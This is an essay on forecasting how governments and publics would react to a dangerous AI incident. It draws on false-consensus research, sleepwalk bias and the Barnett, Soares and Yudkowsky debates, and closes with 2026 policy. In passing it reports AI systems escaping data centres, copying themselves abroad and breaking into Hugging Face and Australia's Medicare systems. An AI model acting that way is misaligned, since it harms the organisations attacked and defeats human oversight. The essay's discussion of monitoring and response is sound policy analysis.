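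The students also judged the characters of two invented people, described to them as earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. Students who refused to wear it themselves drew stronger conclusions about the personality of the person who had agreed than about the one who had refused. A forecaster who would order a shutdown might similarly attribute another government's refusal to greed or hostility, when its officials refused because they had seen different evidence.

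In another of the studies, students described themselves on 34 points and guessed how many students were like them. The results were most striking for political expectations. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within ten years thought that 63% of students expected it too, while those who did not expect it put the figure at 35%. People may therefore be especially likely to assume that others share their forecasts.

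Ross and colleagues noted that false consensus can coexist with pluralistic ignorance. For example, supporters and opponents of a shutdown could both underestimate how many officials wanted one, even if supporters guessed higher than opponents.

### When one's own reaction is good evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that the students might have been reasoning correctly. A student who agrees to wear the sign has learned how one member of the student body responds, and it would be odd to ignore that evidence just because it comes from the student's own choice.

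Dawes's argument uses a standard rule of probability. The rule applies to someone who knows nothing about a large group and considers every possible share of yes answers equally likely. After this person sees *n* members make a choice, *k* of whom say yes, the best estimate of the group's share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no observations, the estimate is 50%. One yes raises it to 67%, and one no lowers it to 33%. The estimates of two rational students who made opposite choices, and who know only their own, should therefore differ by 33 percentage points. The Stanford students' estimates differed by 29 points on average, so the average gap does not show that anyone reasoned badly. The gap for the "Repent" sign was wider, at 40 points. Students also presumably knew something about each other already, which should have narrowed the gap.

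Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, use a stricter definition, under which consensus is false only when people give their own choice more weight than the choice of a randomly selected member of the same group.

By that standard, Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found a real bias. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to guess how many people had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. Under Dawes's rule, after twenty unanimous strangers a student's own preference should have little influence, and the estimates of those who would wear the sign and those who would not should differ by only about four points. The gap began at about 20 points and stayed roughly the same throughout.

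Warnings and feedback also did little to stop people from assuming that others share their views. In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked students to guess what percentage of adults would agree with each of 40 statements about personality. They explained the bias to some students, showed others the true percentage after every guess, and did both for a third group. All three groups kept projecting their own answers onto others.

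But the bias can disappear when people are paid for accurate guesses and shown what some of the others chose. Under these conditions, participants in Engelmann and Strobel's *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2001) gave their own choices too little weight. The difference from Krueger and Clement's earlier result may be due to the payment, or to the fact that their students were only imagining the people they met.

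The 2004 experiment, at the University of Bonn, shows how easily the bias returns. Students in groups of four each decided whether their group would play a lottery. They then guessed how many of twelve students in other groups had chosen to play, with €15 for an exact answer. Some first learned how many people in their own group had chosen the lottery, and they showed almost no false consensus. Others learned only their own winnings, from which they could have worked out the same number. For example, a student who had chosen the lottery and ended up with €16 could deduce that exactly one other group member had chosen it too. Among the students who saw only their winnings, those who had chosen the lottery consistently guessed higher than those who had not.

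Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the students were failing to process information, not overvaluing themselves. This is fairly good news for forecasting, because people can correct the error by looking things up. But a foreign government's past conduct is much harder to find than other students' choices in a lottery.

Vague questions also make projection worse. In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), Thomas Gilovich found a larger false consensus effect on questions that people could interpret in more ways. Asked whether governments would act on a serious AI incident, one reader may imagine hospitals without power and another a few stolen files, and each may think the other is wrong about governments.

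### How the fallacy misleads optimists and pessimists

Suppose two forecasters read the same report of an AI system copying itself abroad. The first would order a shutdown within the hour and predicts that ministers will do the same. The second would feel helpless and wait for someone more senior to speak, and predicts that governments will freeze. Both are mostly describing their own temperament. The second forecaster's error can look like what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming, but people can have that bias even if they would act quickly themselves.

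Dawes's rule suggests how far either forecaster should trust introspection. In the stag hunt, shutting down made sense for country A only if it was at least 75% confident that B would too. If A's only evidence is its own willingness, the rule puts its confidence at 67%, which isn't enough. Seeing one comparable government shut down would raise that to exactly 75%. The rule overstates how confident A should be, because B isn't a random draw from a population of governments like A, but it shows how much one visible example could raise A's confidence.

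People who know a subject well can still assume that others share their views. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) describes research from 2024 in which lobbyists and journalists attributed views to the American public that reflected their own. On foreign policy, however, American elites often seem to underestimate how much the public agrees with them, because they rely on stereotypes of ordinary voters. A forecaster can't correct for both errors by always adjusting in the same direction.

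### Guessing what other people think

An entire population can misjudge what its own members are willing to do. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income every month to fight it. On average, people thought that only 43% of their fellow citizens would give that much.

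If governments and voters make the same mistake about AI, they may hold back from measures that most people would support. But people can tell an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income without having to pay it, so the 43% might forecast actual payments better than the 69%. Some of the gap may also arise because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, and so underestimate large majorities. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* covers a 2026 study with a similar pattern, in which people underestimated common habits and overestimated rarer ones.

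Bursztyn and Yang reviewed research on misperceptions about others and found that telling people the true figures usually changes what they believe. It sometimes changes their behaviour too, but often only immediately afterwards. A government that wanted to use public support for a shutdown might therefore have to publicise that support during the emergency.

Misjudgements of this kind also occur in international politics. Surveys of the American and Chinese publics, and of US political and intellectual elites, found that people's own opinions influenced their guesses about what others thought of climate policy and about whether others expected the two countries to keep their 2014 climate agreement. Most groups also underestimated support for climate policy.

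There is less evidence about AI. In a survey and three laboratory experiments published in June 2026, people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it. This is compatible with widespread dislike of AI, since people can dislike it and still overestimate how much others do. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In one, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. The experiments were about using AI, so they provide little evidence on whether people misjudge each other's support for switching off a dangerous system.

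AI experts misjudge both the public and each other. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American adults and experts who had presented work at AI conferences. According to EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*, 79% of the experts thought people used AI several times a day, while only 27% of the public reported doing so. Some people use AI without noticing it, so the experts' error may be smaller than this gap. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and AI, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17% did.

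### Why knowing what people think doesn't predict what institutions do

Forecasters cannot predict what a government will do from public opinion alone, even if they read that opinion perfectly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump nevertheless opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. According to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), Britain and the European Union also chose lighter rules than they had once planned, although their publics favoured stricter ones.

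Officials may never hear what the public thinks, or may have little reason to respond. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes a study that compared consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, and policymakers rarely showed whether the responses had affected their decisions.

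The procedure for making a decision can matter as much as officials' opinions. Suppose the heads of five offices are each 80% likely to favour a shutdown, and they decide independently. If all five must approve it, the shutdown goes ahead 33% of the time. If any one of them can order it, at least one does so more than 99.9% of the time. Even a forecaster who had interviewed all five at length would therefore need to know whose approval was required.

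Authority and incentives also complicate prediction. Everyone in A's cabinet may want the data centre in D switched off, but none of them can order it. D's energy minister may be just as frightened and still resist, because voters would blame the minister for a blackout but A's company for the attacks.

People are especially likely to overlook these things in foreign governments, as part of a broader tendency to see rivals as more unified than they are. Robert Jervis described this tendency in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and developed the argument in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Decision-makers know about the muddles and quarrels on their own side, but they see mainly the results of those on the other side. An observer who assumes a single plan will find meaning in accidents and suspect deceit when two parts of a government contradict each other.

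On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight to sample the air near the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error by the pilot. Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether it was a provocation, and pointed out that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Jervis also observed that governments learn about each other largely through foreign ministries, and so mistake a foreign ministry's position for that of the whole government. In the four-country case, D's foreign ministry might promise a shutdown while D's energy ministry kept the local copy running. A would probably conclude that D had lied. It would do better to ask which ministry controlled the building and whether that ministry had agreed to the shutdown.

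### The myth of mass panic

Officials often make a similar mistake about the public by expecting a frightening announcement to cause panic. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and one of the first, Enrico Quarantelli, concluded that panicked flight is rare. People usually stay with family and colleagues, help strangers, and try to find out what is happening. In the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, about 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit got out, mostly in an orderly way.

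Delay is often a bigger problem than panic. In May 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. A young busboy had walked onto the stage during a comedy act and told the audience to leave. Many did, but some stayed in their seats because they thought he was part of the show.

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials' fear of public panic can do more harm than the public does. A plausible example is Gromyko, who wanted wording about Chernobyl that would not alarm people. In an AI emergency, a government that kept quiet to prevent panic would also keep hospitals and power companies from learning that they should disconnect vulnerable machines.

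Panic does sometimes happen, and Quarantelli thought it most likely when people believed their only way out was closing. Financial runs have a similar logic, since someone who expects a bank to run out of money gains by withdrawing first. Shoppers emptied shelves in early 2020 for much the same reason. An announcement that an AI system had entered the banking network could therefore cause a run even if nobody fled their home. Governments can prepare for that by guaranteeing deposits and keeping cash available, which would be more useful than saying nothing. Research on fires and earthquakes is also an uncertain guide to how the public would respond to an AI incident they couldn't see or smell. They might carry on as normal.

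### Checking a forecast

The simplest way to check a prediction about an official is to ask what that person is rewarded for. If a minister in D orders a shutdown and the danger turns out to be false, everyone will know that the minister turned off the hospitals' computers, whereas many other people will share the blame if the minister waits and the danger is real. These incentives favour waiting, but they can change. After the Medicare incident, an Australian official probably has more to fear from leaving a warning in an inbox than from waking a minister unnecessarily.

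Past behaviour is usually better evidence than introspection. Suppose that ten governments have faced a comparable choice and three acted quickly. Under Dawes's rule, a forecaster who would also have acted quickly should put the chance that the next government does so at 38%, and one who would not should put it at 31%. Without the record, their estimates would have been 33 points apart. The hard part is choosing comparable cases. China refused to take an American call about a balloon in 2023 but agreed to the AI channel, and both decisions are relevant to whether it would answer a warning about AI.

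Forecasters should also write their predictions down, because people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

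A useful written forecast specifies who will do what, by when, and with what probability. Forecasters can then score it by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who gives every government a 90% chance of acting within three days, when half of them do, will average 0.41, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. The first forecaster would know to be less confident next time.

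Catastrophes are too rare to give forecasters much practice, but smaller questions about the same institutions will be settled soon. Forecasters could start by estimating the chance that Australia will pass its promised AI incident law by the end of 2027, or that the United States and China will name an office to run their channel by June.

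## Whether a warning would move governments to act

A forecast that governments would respond to a dangerous AI incident is hard to score because "respond" could mean that officials and the public pay attention, that governments pass binding rules, that those rules are adequate to prevent a larger disaster, or that governments act together across borders.

People often argue that a warning would lead to serious attention, binding rules, or adequate rules, and then assume the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of serious attention is 95%, the chance of binding rules given attention is 80%, and the chance that those rules are adequate is 30%. The chance of all three is about 23%, so a forecaster who correctly predicts serious attention could still be wrong to conclude that people would be safe.

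Most of the debate concerns warning shots, which are harmful but survivable AI incidents that show the danger of a larger one.

### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016, the researcher Stefan Schubert described sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate people's efforts to prevent a predicted disaster. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, predictions that the world would run out of resources, and Y2K. Schubert argued that in most such cases a catastrophe could have happened, but people worked hard to prevent it and forecasters had not accounted for that work.

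He suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend into the future than to work out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts.

Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, and they are 90% likely to act. A warning about the consequences of inaction would use the 80% figure, but the correct prediction is 17%. A forecaster with sleepwalk bias, who underestimates the chance that governments will act and puts it at only 50%, will predict 45%. If government action would still leave a 60% chance of disaster, the correct prediction is 62% and the biased one is 70%, so the bias hardly matters. Much of the disagreement about AI is about how well government action would work.

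Schubert also noticed that forecasters have a reason to blur the distinction between a warning and a prediction. If everyone assumes that somebody will act, a warning may not worry anyone, whereas a flat prediction of disaster might. If the prediction then leads people to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false. An optimistic prediction can also make itself false, if it persuades people to relax.

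One objection is that Schubert chose examples that fit his claim. People also foresaw the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change, and failed to prevent them. Schubert replied that he was claiming only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than others expect. The Second World War is evidence against this claim only if forecasters in the 1930s expected governments to prevent it.

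Forecasters sometimes make the opposite error of overestimating how well governments will respond. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic, with Britain second. Finding out which error is more common would require a representative sample of past warnings, including what each forecaster expected people to do. Schubert had no such sample, so although sleepwalk bias is plausible, nobody knows how large it is.

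Schubert later listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. The danger may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than their daily concerns. Conflict or free riding may prevent action, and the problem may be technically harder than it looked. Loss of control over an AI system could meet all five conditions, which is a reason to be careful about applying his optimism to AI.

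### Barnett and the inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, applied a similar argument to AI in 2023. He criticised many stories about AI catastrophe for assuming what he called an inattentive humanity. In one, by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, an AI model tries to escape from its data centre and the public forgets the news as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, whereas an escape attempt by a new and increasingly powerful technology would make them worry about what came next.

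Barnett wrote shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. That year Britain had also held an international summit on the subject, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. Barnett thought impressive new language models were the main cause, more than any campaign by people worried about extinction.

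Barnett expected the trend to continue because people plan ahead, consult experts and naturally care about not being killed, and because AI would improve over years rather than overnight. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035. He was more worried about badly designed rules, like the 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying itself was lawful. He therefore favoured careful policy work over public campaigns.

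Some critics replied that people worried about AI had helped bring about the policies of 2023 by campaigning hard for them. If so, it would be a mistake to stop. Others pointed out that China had regulated AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act, without much influence from such campaigners. This supports Barnett's view that regulation comes anyway, but those rules mostly addressed other dangers. Critics also doubted that anyone knew how to test for deception, even if governments were willing to require such tests.

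President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Barnett's best piece of evidence, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Attention had produced a policy, but one that a new president could revoke alone. This setback does not refute Barnett's forecast, which runs to 2035.

### Soares and the failure to restrict virus research

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, was gloomier in 2022. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic's second year, he had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. One test was whether they could get dangerous gain-of-function research banned. Such research gives a virus new abilities, in the worst cases making it deadlier or more contagious. By late 2022, Soares judged that they had achieved almost nothing.

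Soares compared restricting AI with restricting the virus research. Much of that research is publicly funded, few researchers want to do it, and he thought it had little practical value. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments could not restrict the virus research after a pandemic that had killed millions, they were unlikely to restrict AI after a smaller shock.

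Soares considered whether advisers who understood the danger would have more influence once they held more senior posts. He had some sympathy for this view but asked why they would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

His critics listed cases in which governments had responded strongly to a danger:

- After the attacks of September 2001, the United States reorganised its domestic security.
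- Companies and governments repaired their computers before Y2K.
- From 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme.
- NASA began a systematic search for large asteroids in the 1990s, after a comet had struck Jupiter.
- A campaign by Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped to tighten American drink-driving laws.

These cases show that governments can act, sometimes without a disaster on their own soil. One critic suggested that they are more likely to act when the danger threatens decision-makers personally, a response is ready, and the harm arrives suddenly. Y2K fit all three conditions well. A slow rise in AI capability fits them less well, though an attack on a parliament's own computers might fit them just as well as Y2K did.

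Soares's defenders replied that making advanced AI safe is harder than any of these tasks, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. They saw COVID-19 as the best chance anyone was likely to get to see whether outsiders could make a government perform unusually well, not as proof that governments always fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, compared AI to a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from laundry detergent. The weapon would produce gold as it grew, until it passed an unknown size and set the atmosphere on fire.

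That reply makes the listed successes less reassuring, but it treats difficulty as a single scale. Governments sometimes manage a hard task and fail at an easier one because different agencies handle them and different opponents resist them. Virus research had few organised opponents, even if it also had few defenders. When Congress dropped a $30 billion plan for pandemic preparedness from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act, one of Soares's readers blamed a lack of grassroots support. Another asked what campaigns anyone had run. If there were very few, the practice run mostly showed how governments act when hardly anyone campaigns.

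COVID-19 was also an unclear warning about laboratory safety, because scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a lab. If an AI company published logs of its own model attacking a hospital, there would be much less doubt about the cause.

### What the United States did about virus research

American policy has changed since Soares wrote. In December 2022, Congress barred the health department from funding research in countries of concern on viruses that could cause a pandemic. In May 2024, the Biden administration published stricter rules for reviewing dangerous experiments, to take effect a year later.

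On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others without adequate oversight. It also directed agencies to suspend such funding at home until officials had written a new policy, due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

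So Soares's claim that the pandemic had changed nothing no longer holds for the United States. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and a government would need to act far faster against an AI system that was already spreading. The order relied mainly on control of federal funding, although it also required officials to propose ways to govern privately funded work. A later president could revoke it, and it did not bind other countries.

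The order also suggests an answer to Soares's question about 2041. It came after people who believed that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory gained senior posts. A warning may have little effect for years and then matter a great deal once the people who took it seriously are in charge, though they may not choose good policies.

### Minimal and harmful reactions

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) extend the argument from virus research. They note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but that there had been little or no global coordination. They mainly worry that even a large shock might bring a minimal response or one that backfires.

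They doubt that a warning about superintelligence would be clear. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably involve a weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Small incidents might also get people used to the danger, so that a slightly more competent escape attempt might get little attention.

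Even a clear warning may not reveal how to fix the problem. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare. This is a serious problem for making the next model safe, but less of an obstacle to containment, since a government can switch off a data centre without knowing why the model inside it misbehaved.

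Yudkowsky and Soares give the invasion of Iraq as an example of a misdirected reaction. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew an Iraqi government that had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted a ban and were ready to act, but they advise against waiting for such a disaster.

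### Chatham House on crisis as an opening

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House (2026) agree that preparation matters but place more hope in a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. Until then, the United States and China each want an advantage, other countries want access to the technology, and regulators have far less money and expertise than the companies. A crisis can temporarily weaken vetoes and concentrate authority, but the opportunity ends as attention moves on.

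After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments adopted stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board, building on existing institutions. All the major economies had suffered, and officials broadly understood how the crisis had spread. COVID-19 led to few lasting international institutions or rules. Its origin was in dispute, expertise had become a political issue, and governments could blame each other.

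The most relevant case for AI may be WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack helped clarify which targets governments considered off limits, but it produced few new arrangements because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

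Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. They also recommend giving AI safety institutes formal emergency duties, forming cross-border response teams, building shutdown tools into AI systems, and rehearsing. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

The argument for preparing in advance is stronger than the argument that only a crisis will move governments to act. One of the researchers' three examples is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to another group of chemicals. A draft had existed for years before governments were ready to agree, which saved time, but no sudden disaster brought them together. Three cases are also too few to show how often crises lead to good rules, particularly since the researchers chose them to illustrate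 different kinds of response.

They expect a crisis to produce the best results when its cause is undeniable, it harms all the major powers equally, and its field has trusted experts and working institutions. But an AI incident may well begin at a company in one country and damage networks in another, which would make blame more likely than solidarity.

### Attention and regulation in late 2026

The events of September to December 2026 partly test these views. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Australia disclosed the Medicare incident in September. Neither incident did great physical harm, so what followed shows the effect of milder warnings but not how governments would react to a disaster.

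The public noticed the incidents. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, only 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These surveys do not isolate the effect of the incidents, because people were also worried about their jobs. Still, Hobbhahn's scenario, in which the public forgets an escape attempt within days, now looks much less realistic. Schubert and Barnett were right about public attention, at least for a few months.

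According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A government could satisfy many voters with rules that Yudkowsky and Soares would consider useless.

The evidence on regulation is more mixed. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws came months before the Hugging Face attack, so they support Barnett's claim that legislators would regulate AI without waiting for a disaster, but they are poor evidence that warning shots work.

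In Congress, proposals became noticeably stricter during 2026:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| June | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Would override them for three years |
| September | Senate draft with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Would override them |
| December | Three bills creating a regulator that could block dangerous models | Would leave stronger state laws in place |

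A safety group complained at the time that the June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), did too little about advanced AI. Stan (2026) describes the September version in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called the willingness to leave state laws alone a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. Trahan sponsored both the June draft and one of the December bills. Another December bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

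This is the best evidence from 2026 that alarm can move legislators. But none of the three December bills had become law by early that month, and one was still a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The president and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor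 should check it independently, and a committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties, although its text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

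The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Step each company has agreed to take | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
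| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The move from a one-page pact to dated commitments took two months, which is fast compared with most agreements in this field. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and will write those standards themselves. The auditors could help improve the standards, or could end up certifying that a company follows weak rules.

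The accord fits a suggestion a reader made to Soares in 2022, that a warning shot might lead companies to take more care even if governments passed no laws. So far, the companies have promised to check their work more carefully, but not to do less of it. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could make confident decisions about safety, but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

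On whether governments' response would be adequate, events so far favour Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of a minimal reaction. But it is still early, and the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis took years to write. The December bills would give a regulator powers that the accord lacks. If Congress passed one and the regulator blocked a dangerous model, Barnett's view would look much stronger.

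### International action

A warning can improve one country's rules without improving countries' joint response. The accord's four layers might have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare intrusion sooner, since they cover models that enter other systems. But as Mascellino describes them, the internal team and the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the layers includes a duty to tell Australia.

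Chatham House's conditions help explain why the incidents of 2026 led to so little international agreement. The incidents harmed a few organisations rather than every major power, and the governments involved disagreed about what they meant. The United States saw them as a case for companies policing themselves, while others at the Security Council wanted common rules. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, which is more than many people would have expected from Soares's argument. The incidents may have encouraged that agreement, but the two governments had decided in May, before either incident, to resume their talks on AI.

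Governments can act internationally before they have adequate national laws. Two governments can warn each other about an escaped model even if neither has restricted the company that built it. They could also follow Chatham House's advice and draft a wider notification agreement now. If a more serious incident then made governments briefly willing to sign one, they would not have to spend that time defining what counts as an incident.
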